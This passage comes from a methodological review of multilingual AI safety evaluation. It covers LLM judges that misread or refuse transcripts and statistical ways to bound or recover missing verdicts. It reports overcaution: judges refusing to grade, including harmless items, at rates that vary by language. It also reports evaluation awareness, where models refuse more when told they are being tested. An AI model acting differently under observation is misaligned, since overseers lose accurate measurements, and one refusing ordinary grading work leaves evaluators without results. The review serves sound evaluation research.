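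On ordinary medical questions, refusals are much rarer. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 questions to four commercial models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused most often, at 0.44% overall. It refused no questions in English or German, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. Swahili and Zulu account for 14 of its roughly 16 refusals.

Whether a model answers a political question can depend on the language. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) used questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Six of eight models that gave factual answers in English refused or steered the answer in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 English questions, including some about the Tiananmen protests, but refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese. A count of refusals can miss the steered answers. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025)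 asked 14 models about political figures in the six official UN languages, and looked for both outright refusals and answers that leave out or play down key facts.

Differences between languages can also disappear when models are told they are being tested. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four models requests in English and five Indian languages, sometimes adding a note that the conversation was a safety test. The note raised refusals of harmful requests by 10.6 percentage points in English and 14.4 in the Indian languages, which brought the two refusal rates level. It also raised refusals of harmless requests in the Indian languages from 6.9% to 11.3%. A test that models recognise may therefore show them to be equally safe across languages when they are not in ordinary use.

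### Judges that misread refusals

Most of these studies used a judge to decide which replies were refusals or which were safe. Judges do this better in some languages than in others.

AI safety institutes and government bodies from several countries, including Singapore, Japan, Canada and Kenya, compared one judge's labels with those of human annotators in ten languages. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) gives the share of labels on which they disagreed:

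| Language | Judge and annotators disagreed |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The most common cause was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted such replies because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model explained what the test would need and suggested getting legal advice. The judge rated this acceptable, but the human annotator thought the reply encouraged the test.

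Refusals are also worded differently across languages. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct "no", which would seem impolite. In Cantonese, they sometimes suggested a legal alternative, or advised the user against the act instead of saying they wouldn't help. A judge or phrase search that looks for "I cannot help with that" could easily miss these refusals.

The judge's errors are large compared with the differences an evaluator would want to measure. Both tested models stayed within roughly 10 to 15 points of their English results in every language, according to the human labels. A judge that is wrong about 18.9% of Japanese replies could create or hide a gap of that size if its errors mostly went in one direction. The human labels are also uncertain because most languages had few annotators, so some of the variation in the table may come from the annotators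 rather than the judge.

Garg and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B as a judge to label each reply as a refusal, as compliance or as unusable. A native speaker of each Indian language then reviewed 320 of the judge's labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.91 in Hindi and at least 0.85 in every other language except Telugu, where it was 0.56. Four prompts caused 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu. Each prompt had up to 20 replies, because four models answered it under five introductory notes, so one prompt that confused the judge could produce many wrong labels. Without those four prompts, the disagreement rate in Telugu would fall from 21% to 8% or 9%.

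A second AI judge, GPT-6 Luna, did not expose the problem. It labelled a sample of 7,200 replies, and its kappa with Gemma was at least 0.86 in every language, including Telugu. Two judges may share a mistake that a native speaker would notice. The human check had only one reviewer per language, and reviewers could see the judge's label, which probably raised their agreement with it.

*IndicSafe* (2026) reports lower agreement for a harder task. GPT-4o labelled 60,000 replies in South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Bilingual reviewers checked 5% of them, and kappa was about 0.64.

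An AI judge can be more accurate in other languages than in English. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models in five European languages and compared the labels of its judge, GPT-5.5, with human ones. GPT-5.5 judged safety best in English, but its F1 score for recognising refusals was 0.80 in English and 0.92 in Spanish and French. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect judge would score 1. These differences could be partly due to chance, since there were only about 50 replies per language.

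Small models trained to detect refusals have the same weakness. Azime and colleagues trained their own detector and compared it with an existing multilingual one, which had not learned any African languages and reads only the first 512 tokens (word pieces) of its input. Their detector's F1 was above 0.90, while the existing one's was below 0.70. The existing detector also found fewer refusals in the African languages than theirs did, so researchers who relied on it would have overstated how much less the models refuse in those languages than in English.

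### Judges that refuse

Very few researchers have measured whether judges themselves refuse more in some languages than in others. The best evidence comes from an experiment that Azime and colleagues ran while choosing their judge. They asked three models to assess replies to their test requests and counted the judgements that failed or were blocked by a filter. They retried each of these up to three times to avoid counting connection errors.

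| Judge | Harmful requests, English | Harmful requests, African languages | Harmless requests, English | Harmless requests, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini rarely refused in English but gave no verdict on more than a third of the harmful requests in the African languages, which an English-only trial would have missed. Claude Fable 5 failed on most harmful requests in every language, and Azime and colleagues stopped its run early to save money. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 1 of 928 harmful requests in English and 1 of 928 in the African languages, so the team used it for the main study.

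The table combines ten languages, so it can't show whether Gemini's refusals came mainly from a few of them. Language also may not fully explain the refusals. The requests were the same in English and the African languages, but the tested models' replies differed. If the replies in African languages contained more harmful advice, a filter could have blocked them for that reason.

Savoldi and colleagues found no such pattern in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. OpenAI's moderation filter stopped GPT-5.5 from judging 300 of more than 62,000 items (0.5%), spread evenly across the languages. The researchers read 50 of the 300, found that all were safe, and labelled the whole group as safe refusals. If those 50 were a random sample, probably no more than about 18 of the 300 (6%) were harmful, which is too few to affect the results.

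Other studies of judge refusals don't show whether refusal rates differ by language. Menezes and colleagues' judge refused prompts in Portuguese, but the study had no matching English run, and Bellibatlu and colleagues tested judges only in English. Nobody seems to have counted how often judges refuse political material in each language, although tested systems differ most sharply on that material. A judge built on GLM-Z1 might well grade an English answer about Tiananmen and refuse to grade the same answer in Chinese.

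### Equal harm that looks unequal

Suppose a chatbot produces harmful replies 10% of the time in both language A and language B. The judge is always correct when it answers, and it answers for 98% of the harmless replies in both languages. For harmful replies, it answers 90% of the time in A but only 50% in B.

| | Harmful, with verdict | Harmless, with verdict | Coverage | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
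| Language A | 90 of 100 | 882 of 900 | 97.2% | 9.3% |
| Language B | 50 of 100 | 882 of 900 | 93.2% | 5.4% |

The chatbot appears much safer in B only because verdicts are missing, yet the difference would pass a significance test. By the odds formula, the chatbot could cause harm up to 16.7% of the time in B before it looked more harmful than in A.

The rates that Azime and colleagues measured would have similar effects. If harmful transcripts went without a verdict as often as harmful requests did in their table, a true harm rate of 10% would appear as 9.5% in English and 6.6% in the African languages with Gemini, and as 4.1% and 3.5% with Claude Fable 5. Claude's figures are further from the true rate, but they differ less between languages because it skips most of the harmful items in both. A judge that refuses often in every language can therefore distort a comparison between languages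 less than one that refuses mainly in one.

These figures are only illustrations, because the labels in that table describe the requests, not the replies. A blocked item can contain a harmful request that the tested system safely refused, as in the cases Savoldi and colleagues read. Many safety benchmarks consist entirely of harmful requests. If a filter blocked those at random, the harm rate among the rest would be right on average. If it mainly blocked the most blatant requests, which tested systems probably also refuse most readily, the rate would be too high. An evaluator can't tell whether a language's figure is too high or too low without knowing which replies are missing.

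### Checking coverage in each language

The evaluator in the example would learn little from overall coverage, which differs by only four points between the languages. She needs separate coverage figures for harmful and harmless items in each language. With 40 known harmful replies per language, she could expect about 36 verdicts in A and 20 in B, a clear difference. She would have to label about 400 replies in each language to find those 40. She could instead translate 40 from an English collection, but she would then learn only how the judge treats translated text.

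Native speakers can also read the items the judge skipped, which in the example are 28 replies in A and 68 in B. Reviewers who read these 96 of the 2,000 replies would find the missing 10 harmful replies in A and 50 in B, and both harm rates would return to 10%. The reviewers should know the region as well as the language. The Canadian team that checked Cantonese for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science found that the judge did not take regional context into account.

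Using the same prompts in every language helps separate the effect of language from that of content. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* reports that Gemma 2 9B refused to rewrite more than 40% of hateful posts in Spanish, while GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% in Chinese. But the posts came from a different collection in each language, so the Spanish ones may have contained more content that triggers refusals.

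Even when a prompt is translated well, it may be more harmful in some countries than in others. One prompt in the joint exercise used T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* to test for copyright violations. The Canadian team pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there.

Matching prompts do not produce matching replies either. In the same exercise, more than 80% of the differences between English and non-English evaluations arose because the replies differed in content. To isolate the effect of language on the judge, an evaluator has to give it the same reply in several languages.

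If a judge refuses too often in one language, the simplest remedy is to use another judge, as Azime and colleagues did. A judge that refuses less often can still be wrong, so they asked native speakers of Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba to check labels from the new judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The speakers agreed with the labels in 87% to 96% of cases.

### Judging in translation

Another option is to translate each transcript into a language in which the judge refuses less. Gemini failed on 36.3% of harmful requests in African languages and 5.2% in English, so translating those transcripts into English might recover most of the missing verdicts. Azime and colleagues did not test this, as their English figures come from replies that models originally wrote in English.

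For a related task in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, researchers translated hateful English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them without the hate, and translated the results back. Refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. But the researchers suspect that models refuse less in Chinese because they are worse at noticing harmful Chinese text, and they warn that translation may affect the detection of unsafe content.

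Translation could lead a judge to answer more often but flag fewer harmful replies. In language B, the judge gives a verdict on 50 of 100 harmful replies. If it recognised 90% of those as harmful, it would flag 45. If translation raised the number of verdicts to 90, the judge would have to recognise at least half of those 90 replies as harmful to flag as many as before. An evaluator who looked only at coverage would see a large improvement even if the judge flagged fewer harmful replies.

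Translation can also change the verdict on an item the judge was willing to assess. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* tested six judges on the same replies in English and in machine translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. On 56 exchanges about violence, crime and similar subjects, the agreement between a judge's safety verdicts in different languages ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, depending on the judge, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does. In one example about advice in a regulated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash called a Hindi reply unsafe because it lacked warnings, but accepted the English original, which also lacked them.

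Agreement between the six judges on those 56 exchanges also fell, from an alpha of 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu, though their raw agreement barely moved, from 92% to 90%. When nearly all the labels are the same, judges agree most of the time by chance, so raw agreement can stay high even when consistency falls. All of these translations were from English, and the results may differ for transcripts translated into English.

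A translator may also refuse. The researchers who prepared the Swiss court passages found that most mainstream language models would not translate some of them, so they used Grok 4.3 because its safeguards were weak. A transcript that the translator refuses never reaches the judge, so the evaluator has to count it as a missing verdict. Translation software can also clean up a garbled reply, so the judge might see a clear English refusal where the user got nonsense. That would hide the incidental non-assistance that Azime and colleagues found.

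An evaluator can test for these effects by having the judge assess a sample in the original and in translation, then asking a native speaker to settle cases where the verdicts differ or only one version got a verdict.

### Recommendations for multilingual judges

Most researchers who use judges across languages do less checking than this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual settings or for low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. In 23 papers, researchers compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge for conversations in five languages and checked it against human ratings only in English. Fifteen papers used judges from a single model family.

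The review recommends testing a judge in every language where it will be used, and having people assess at least a small sample in low-resource languages. Researchers should record who those people are and how well they know the language and the subject. They should also check whether an older automatic measure would work as well, and treat knowledge of a culture or a specialist field as separate from knowledge of the language.

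In its exercise, the International Network also suggests trying several judges, wordings and prompt languages before settling on one, and automatically sending borderline cases to people. It recommends repeating runs and adding labels for gibberish, off-topic replies and mixed languages, so that annotators don't have to force these into "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

All of this advice concerns the verdicts a judge gives, so it would not have revealed that Gemini skipped seven times as many harmful requests in African languages as in English. Azime and colleagues showed this by publishing a small table of the number of failed judgements for each judge, split by English or African language and by harmful or harmless request. Other teams could add the same table to their own results.

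## How can missing verdicts be bounded or recovered?

A count of failed judgements shows how many verdicts are missing, but an evaluator usually wants a harm rate for the full set, including the items nobody judged. She can get one by making assumptions about those items or by collecting new information about them. If she does neither, she can still report a range of possible rates. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which an analyst's conclusions become less credible as her assumptions get stronger.

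In the running example, suppose the evaluator knows the true labels of the 940 transcripts that received a verdict, perhaps because people checked them. Of those 940, 60 are harmful. She knows nothing about the labels of the 60 transcripts the judge skipped.

### Worst-case bounds

The harm rate is lowest if every skipped transcript is harmless and highest if every one is harmful. With $R=1$ for a transcript that has a verdict, $Z=1$ for a harmful one, and $\mu_1$ for the harmful share among those with a verdict,

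$$P(R=1)\,\mu_1 \;\le\; E[Z] \;\le\; P(R=1)\,\mu_1 + P(R=0)$$

The lower bound is 60/1,000, or 6%, and the upper bound is 120/1,000, or 12%. The distance between them always equals the share of verdicts that are missing, which is 6 percentage points here. Every rate in between fits the data equally well.

More data of the same kind, even an unlimited sample, would not narrow this range of 6% to 12%. If the 1,000 transcripts are a random sample of the agent's work, sampling error widens the range to about 4.5% to 14.0%. With 100,000 transcripts and the same proportions, it would be 5.9% to 12.2%.

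For ratings, Chen and colleagues show that the gap between the lowest and highest possible average is the missing share times the length of the scale. In the Portuguese benchmark that Menezes and colleagues ran, the judge rated answers from 1 to 10 and skipped two of the six prompts, so the gap for each model is 9 × 2/6, or 3 points. The best model averaged 9.75 on the four scored prompts, so its average over all six could be anywhere from 6.8 to 9.8.

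The statistician William Cochran discussed such bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too wide to be useful, according to *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2016). Manski revived the idea in 1989, and it is now a standard part of econometrics. Cochran's objection is fair for a judge that refuses a quarter of its items, but many judges skip only a few percent, which makes the bounds narrower. They can still be wide compared with the harm rate if harm is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful and the judge skips 26, including 4 of the harmful ones. The bounds on the harm rate are then 0.6% and 3.2%, so the upper bound is more than five times the lower.

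Comparing two systems is harder because their uncertainties add. Worst-case bounds on a difference often include zero, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). In the earlier example of systems A and B, the verdicts made A look safer although it was more harmful. A had 60 known harmful outputs and 60 without a verdict, so its rate is between 6% and 12%. B had 76 known harmful outputs and 24 without a verdict, so its rate is between 7.6% and 10%. A's rate could be anything from 4.0 points below B's to 4.4 points above it. The evaluator still can't rank the systems, but she would no longer report that A is safer.

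She can narrow the bounds by separating causes of missingness. Jiang and Ding assume that some gaps have nothing to do with the missing value, while others may depend on it in any way at all. Suppose that $T$ of the $N$ transcripts lack a verdict because of random server timeouts and $U$ because of refusals, and let $H$ be the number of known harmful transcripts. The timed-out transcripts should then be about as harmful as the full set, so she can leave them out:

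$$\frac{H}{N-T} \;\le\; \text{harm rate} \;\le\; \frac{H+U}{N-T}$$

With 20 timeouts and 40 refusals, the range shrinks from 6–12% to 6.1–10.2%. Jiang and Ding applied the method to an HIV survey in rural Malawi. Treating people who had moved away as missing at random, but not people who refused to answer or were in hospital, made the bounds less than half as wide. They also suggest moving doubtful causes between the two groups to see how much the range changes. An evaluator could do this with timeouts that mainly affect long transcripts.

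### Tipping-point analysis

An evaluator often needs to know only whether the harm rate is below some limit. In a *tipping-point analysis*, the evaluator starts from the claim that it is and calculates how high the harm rate among items with missing verdicts would have to be to overturn that claim.

Suppose a company says that fewer than 8% of its agent's transcripts are harmful. If $k$ of the 60 skipped transcripts are harmful, the rate is $(60+k)/1{,}000$, so the claim is true if and only if $k$ is below 20, a third of the skipped transcripts.

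Whether that is plausible depends on what else the evaluator knows. If the skipped transcripts resembled the answered ones, about 4 of them would be harmful and the claim would hold. But if they resembled the answered hacking transcripts, as in the earlier example, about 40 would be harmful, twice the tipping point. To defend the claim, the company would need a good reason to think its judge had skipped mainly harmless transcripts.

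Sampling error lowers the tipping point. If the claim is about all of the agent's work and the 1,000 transcripts are a random sample, the upper end of a 95% interval passes 8% once 5 of the skipped transcripts are harmful. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* gives a similar example with simulated patient questionnaires. The treatment's estimated benefit lost statistical significance if treated patients who did not respond were about 4.7 points worse off than predicted, and it disappeared at 7.2 points. An evaluator should say whether her tipping point is for the estimate or for the end of the interval.

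To compare two systems, she can vary the assumptions about both. The apparent ranking reverses, making System A more harmful than B, if A's 60 missing outputs contain at least 17 more harmful ones than B's 24. If all of B's missing outputs are harmless, for example, 17 harmful ones among A's are enough.

### Bounds and shared items in JudgeSense

Bellibatlu and colleagues applied worst-case bounds to a real judge's consistency, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer under two wordings of the same instruction. On the COVID-19 passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals left 130 of 500 such comparisons without a result. Its consistency was 0.486 if it would have contradicted itself in all 130, and 0.746 if it would have agreed with itself in all of them. So rewording the instruction changed Sonnet's answer between about a quarter and a half of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues say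 they prefer to publish this wide range rather than a single figure based on an assumption that nobody can check.

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered passages that Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.7 had refused, which could have made comparing the judges unfair. The team repeated the comparison on the 187 of 250 items that all three judges had answered under both wordings. The estimates changed by only −0.008 for Haiku, −0.001 for Opus and +0.003 for Sonnet, so the differences between the judges do not come from answering different items.

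*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on agents' use of software tools, also compares its six judges on identical records. This is fair but gives no information about the excluded items. The 63 items excluded from the Claude comparison include the ones Sonnet refused, so we can't infer from the small changes how consistent Sonnet would have been on those. Adding judges makes the problem worse because it can only shrink the shared set.

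When wording affects refusal, even one judge's consistency on the items it answers can mislead. Suppose an evaluator tests a judge on 100 items under an old and a new wording. On 80 clear items, the new wording changes 4 verdicts. On 20 borderline items, it would change 10 verdicts, but it makes the judge refuse all 20. Consistency on the answered items is 76/80, or 95%. If the judge had answered every item, consistency would have been only 86%, because the new wording changes verdicts more often on the borderline items. Statisticians call this *selection on a post-treatment variable*, because the researcher drops items based on refusal, which the treatment (the new wording) can affect.

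### Weighting and imputation

An evaluator who needs a single estimate can assume that the verdicts are missing at random given what she has recorded. One way to use this assumption is *inverse-probability weighting*. She estimates each transcript's chance of a verdict, $\hat\pi(X_i)$, from recorded features such as topic, and divides each known label by that chance:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\frac{Z_i}{\hat\pi(X_i)}$$

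In the earlier example, counting each hacking verdict twice gave 10%. This was a simple case of weighting, in which hacking verdicts had a weight of 2 and all others a weight of 1.

*Doubly weighted M-estimation for nonrandom assignment and missing outcomes* (2020) uses such weights for missing outcomes in economics and lists missing at random among its key assumptions. The weights are wrong if refusal depends on harm itself. In the earlier example, the judge skipped only harmful hacking transcripts, so reweighting by topic still gave 10% when the true rate was 12%. It gave every judged hacking transcript a weight of 2, but the harmful ones needed 2.5 and the harmless ones needed 1.

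Weights can also make an estimate unstable. If the judge gives verdicts on only 2 of 100 transcripts on some topic, each of the two stands for 50. Changing one of their labels from harmless to harmful would raise the estimated harm rate for the whole set by 5 percentage points.

*Imputation* fills in the missing labels, most simply with one guess for each. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 language models to choose between two defensible options in dilemmas about cultural values. Their main analysis excludes refusals and unreadable answers, which made up 1.8% to 2.5% of responses. A second version replaces each with the most common response to the same item. This is a reasonable check when so little is missing. In the running example, however, the most common label is "harmless", so the same rule would give a harm rate of 6%, the lowest possible.

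A single guess also hides how uncertain it is. *Multiple imputation*, which Rubin developed, fills the gaps many times with random draws from a model of the missing values. If the evaluator makes $M$ completed data sets and gets an estimate $\hat\mu_m$ from each, the combined estimate and its variance are

$$\bar\mu=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat\mu_m, \qquad T=\bar W+\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)B$$

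Here $\bar W$ is the average sampling variance within the data sets and $B$ is the variance between their estimates.

In the hacking example, 40 of the 60 hacking transcripts with a verdict were harmful, so the model gives each of the 60 skipped transcripts about a two-thirds chance of being harmful. The software varies this chance slightly between data sets because 40/60 is an estimate. In most completed data sets, 30 to 50 of the 60 skipped transcripts are harmful. This gives an estimated harm rate of 10% for the full 1,000, with an interval of about 9% to 11%.

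That interval is much narrower than the worst-case range only because the evaluator assumed that verdicts were missing at random. If all 60 skipped transcripts were harmful, the evaluator would calculate the same interval, even though the true rate would be 12%. Manski considers the missing-at-random assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments, and an evaluator has a specific reason to doubt it when the judge has a safety filter.

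She can test how much the result depends on the assumption by making the imputed values steadily worse or better. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two drug trials, evoke and evoke+, in which researchers add penalties to the imputed values until the conclusion changes. In the hacking example, the odds of harm among transcripts with a verdict are 2 to 1. The overall harm rate would fall below 8% only if the odds among the skipped transcripts were below 1 to 2, a quarter as high. Someone who knows what the judge's filter blocks may find this comparison of odds easier to assess than the equivalent claim that fewer than 20 of the 60 skipped transcripts are harmful.

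### Selection models and shadow variables

Other methods allow refusal to depend on harm but require a different assumption. A *selection model*, such as the one the economist James Heckman published in 1979, uses two linked equations to describe the outcome and the chance of observing it, and fits both to the data. A *pattern-mixture model* specifies how answered and skipped items differ. Both give a single estimate, but Chen and colleagues point out that the equations may be wrong. The evaluator cannot check them against the skipped transcripts, which have no labels.

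Chen and colleagues propose using a second measurement, called a *weak shadow variable*, that exists for every item, including those with missing outcomes. It need not be accurate, but among items with the same true outcome and the same recorded features, it must be unrelated to whether the outcome is missing.

In the running example, suppose a simple classifier reads all 1,000 transcripts. Among those with known labels, it flags 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. It also flags 34 of the 60 that the judge skipped. If $k$ of those 60 are harmful and the classifier's rates are the same for them,

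$$0.8k + 0.1(60-k) = 34$$

so $k=40$ and the harm rate is 10%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction again, applied to the skipped transcripts alone.

The method fails if the classifier behaves differently on skipped transcripts than on judged ones with the same true label. Suppose the judge's filter blocks the most blatant attack code, and the classifier recognises 95% of blatant cases. It would then flag 40 of the skipped transcripts, and the equation would give about 49 harmful transcripts instead of 40. A classifier that reacts to the same alarming words as the filter is therefore a poor choice. Chen and colleagues advise prompting for features of the outcome itself, such as whether an agent completed a task, and avoiding anything that might directly affect whether a response is missing. Their method also lets the analyst relax the assumption gradually and see how quickly the range widens.

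When there are only two possible labels, any classifier that flags them at different rates gives a single estimate, apart from sampling error, but for ratings from 1 to 5, a yes/no classifier usually gives only a range. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with customer-service conversations, where the missing outcomes were customers' ratings, the ranges were about 89% narrower than the worst-case bounds. Nobody has yet tested the method on judge refusals.

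### Labelling a random sample of skipped items

The most dependable remedy is to have people label a random sample of the items the judge skipped. Because the sample is random, the evaluator does not need to know why the judge skipped them.

Suppose reviewers read a random 30 of the 60 skipped transcripts and find that 20 are harmful. The evaluator estimates that two-thirds of all 60 skipped transcripts, or 40, are harmful. Adding the 60 harmful transcripts she already knew about gives 100 in 1,000, an estimated harm rate of 10%.

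To find the margin of error, let $m$ be the number of skipped items, $n$ the number that people label and $\hat p$ the harmful share they find. The standard error of $\hat p$ is

$$\text{SE}(\hat p)=\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{n}{m}\right)\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}}=\sqrt{\frac12\times\frac{0.667\times0.333}{29}}=0.062$$

The factor $1-n/m$ appears because the reviewers have already read half of the skipped transcripts, so only the other half is uncertain. Multiplying 0.062 by 60 gives a standard error of 3.7 transcripts, and 1.96 standard errors is 7.3. The number of harmful transcripts among the 60 is therefore between about 33 and 47. This puts the harm rate for the full 1,000 between 9.3% and 10.7%, a range of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 6 before the reviewers labeled 30 transcripts.

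The calculation is a form of inverse-probability weighting. Each reviewed transcript had a one-in-two chance of selection, so it counts twice, and 60 + 20 × 2 is again 100. *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* gives the general formula, which divides each sampled value by its chance of selection. Here the evaluator set those chances herself, but when she weights a judge's verdicts, she has to guess them from topic and other records.

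If the 1,000 transcripts are a sample of the agent's work, she has to add the ordinary sampling error, and the interval becomes about 8.0% to 12.0%. Labelling the other 30 skipped transcripts would narrow it only to about 8.1% to 11.9%, so she would do better to spend the effort on new transcripts.

The follow-up also narrows the estimate of the judge's recall. The judge flagged 54 harmful transcripts and cleared 6. Before the follow-up, it could have skipped anywhere from 0 to 60 harmful transcripts, so its recall over all harmful transcripts was between 45% and 90%. After the follow-up, the range is about 50% to 58%.

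Checking a sample of the skipped transcripts can test the assumption behind weighting by topic, which is that the judge refuses harmful and harmless transcripts on the same topic equally often. If all 60 skipped transcripts are about hacking, the weighting predicts that two-thirds of them are harmful. Finding 20 harmful transcripts in a sample of 30 is consistent with this, whereas finding 28 would have been strong evidence that the judge refused harmful hacking transcripts more often than harmless ones.

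Survey researchers have used this method since 1946, when Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed mailing everyone a cheap questionnaire and then sending interviewers to a sample of the people who did not reply. Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, explains that the method lets a survey organisation concentrate its effort on the sampled cases. Medical researchers call it *double sampling*. Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Double sampling for informatively missing data in electronic health record-based comparative effectiveness*, recommend it for health records whose gaps may depend on the missing outcomes, as in their study of patients after weight-loss surgery.

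Following up on missing cases can greatly change a conclusion. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* reports on clinics in four provinces of Zambia that had lost contact with 17% of their patients. Researchers tried to trace 2,892 of the 28,111 lost patients, about a tenth, and learned whether the patient was alive in 75% of those cases. An estimated 17% of the lost patients had died. Adding this information raised the estimated two-year death rate among all patients from 1.9% to 7.0%.

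The researchers could not determine what had happened to the remaining quarter, and transcript reviewers will also sometimes be unable to choose a label. The evaluator can put worst-case bounds on the transcripts that stay unlabelled. Suppose the reviewers find 20 harmful transcripts and 7 harmless ones, and can't decide about 3. The harmful share of the sample is then between 20/30 and 23/30, which puts the estimated harm rate between 10.0% and 10.6%, before sampling error. This range is a tenth as wide as the original 6-point range because a tenth of the sample is still unlabelled.

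The sample must be random, because reviewers who start with the shortest transcripts, or stop when the material becomes unpleasant, may label a milder set than the one the judge skipped. The evaluator should draw the sample before anyone reads the transcripts and count any that reviewers give up on as missing. She can sample more heavily from a topic or language that worries her, provided she records each transcript's chance of selection and weights its label by the inverse of that chance.

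The number of skipped transcripts that need review depends much less on the volume of traffic than on the precision required. If an agent produced a million transcripts and the judge skipped 60,000, reviewing a random 400 of the skipped ones would be enough to estimate the overall harm rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. The sample can be this small because the skipped transcripts make up only 6% of the total.

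Marking items for human review does not by itself bound or recover the missing verdicts. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues describe a judge that "flags the instance for human review" when it remains unsure, but according to a footnote, nobody carried out the review, and those items were left out of the automated evaluation. This is fine for testing an abstention rule, but a team that wants a harm rate has to get labels for those items.

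### Asking a second judge

A second AI judge costs less than human reviewers and can read every item the first judge skipped. This works well if the two judges refuse different items. Haiku answered the passages that Sonnet refused, and in Azime and colleagues' African-language tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on almost none of the harmful requests that often blocked Gemini and Claude.

As with abstentions, adding a second judge helps less the more its refusals overlap with the first judge's. A second judge that skipped 6% of transcripts independently of the first would leave only 3 or 4 of the 60 transcripts the first judge skipped without a verdict, but one with the same filter could leave all 60.

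Partial overlap can be more misleading. Suppose the second judge answers 30 of the 60, correctly finds that 12 are harmful, and refuses the rest. If the evaluator assumes that the other 30 are similar, she estimates 24 harmful transcripts among the 60 and a harm rate of 8.4%. But if 40 of the 60 are harmful, then 28 of the 30 it refused are harmful, and the second judge answered the milder cases. The human reviewers also labelled 30 transcripts, but theirs were a random half of the 60, and their labels gave the right answer. From the second judge's verdicts, the evaluator can conclude only that the harm rate is between 7.2% and 10.2%.

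A second judge can also make the same mistakes as the first. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli, which found that nine leading judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes, because their errors overlapped. Kohli's paper measured errors, not refusals, but it is a reason to check a second judge's verdicts against human labels on the skipped items. Good accuracy on ordinary transcripts may not carry over to those items. Teams that already pass low-confidence verdicts to a stronger judge need the same check before they send it refused items.

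### Rewording and retrying

An evaluator can also ask the same judge again, though researchers disagree about whether to do so. *AgentJudgeBench* reran missing verdicts up to twice, then excluded the roughly 3.3% that were still missing, about 10,500 cases. It links these failures to very long outputs from the tested models, which came close to the length limits of some judges, particularly Claude Sonnet 4.5, and which retrying can't shorten. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead counts every invalid output as an error and never reruns it for a better answer.

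Retrying after a dropped connection is harmless because the judge never processed the item, but retrying after a malformed reply or an abstention changes what the evaluation measures. Suppose that on a difficult transcript, a judge gives an unreadable answer 80% of the time, "safe" 15% of the time and "harmful" 5% of the time. Software that retries until it gets a verdict will record "safe" three times out of four, and the final data won't show that the judge usually failed to answer. The resulting accuracy figure describes the judge together with its retry rule, so it applies only to a deployed system that uses the same rule.

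Rewording the instruction may recover few refusals. Bellibatlu and colleagues made each comparison with two calls, one for each wording of the instruction. On the COVID-19 passages, they report that Sonnet refused 249 calls and that 130 comparisons had no result. If those 130 are exactly the comparisons with a refusal, Sonnet refused both wordings in 119 of them and only one wording in the other 11, so switching wordings would have avoided a refusal in at most 11. Both wordings were short and plain, however, and a prompt that explains why the judge is reading the material might do better.

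Even a successful rewording leaves a data set that mixes verdicts from two prompts. If the new prompt makes the judge more likely to call transcripts safe, the recovered ones will look less harmful than they are. The evaluator can detect this by running the new prompt on a random sample of transcripts the judge already labelled under the old one. If the verdicts often differ, she should rerun the whole set with the new prompt. She should also have people label a few of the recovered transcripts, because the judge may not treat material it once refused the same way as the rest.

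## What should an evaluation report state?

Readers can put worst-case bounds on a published harm rate only if they know how many items the judge skipped. Researchers rarely report that number, and some widely used evaluation software leaves skipped items out of the average by default.

### What researchers report about their judges

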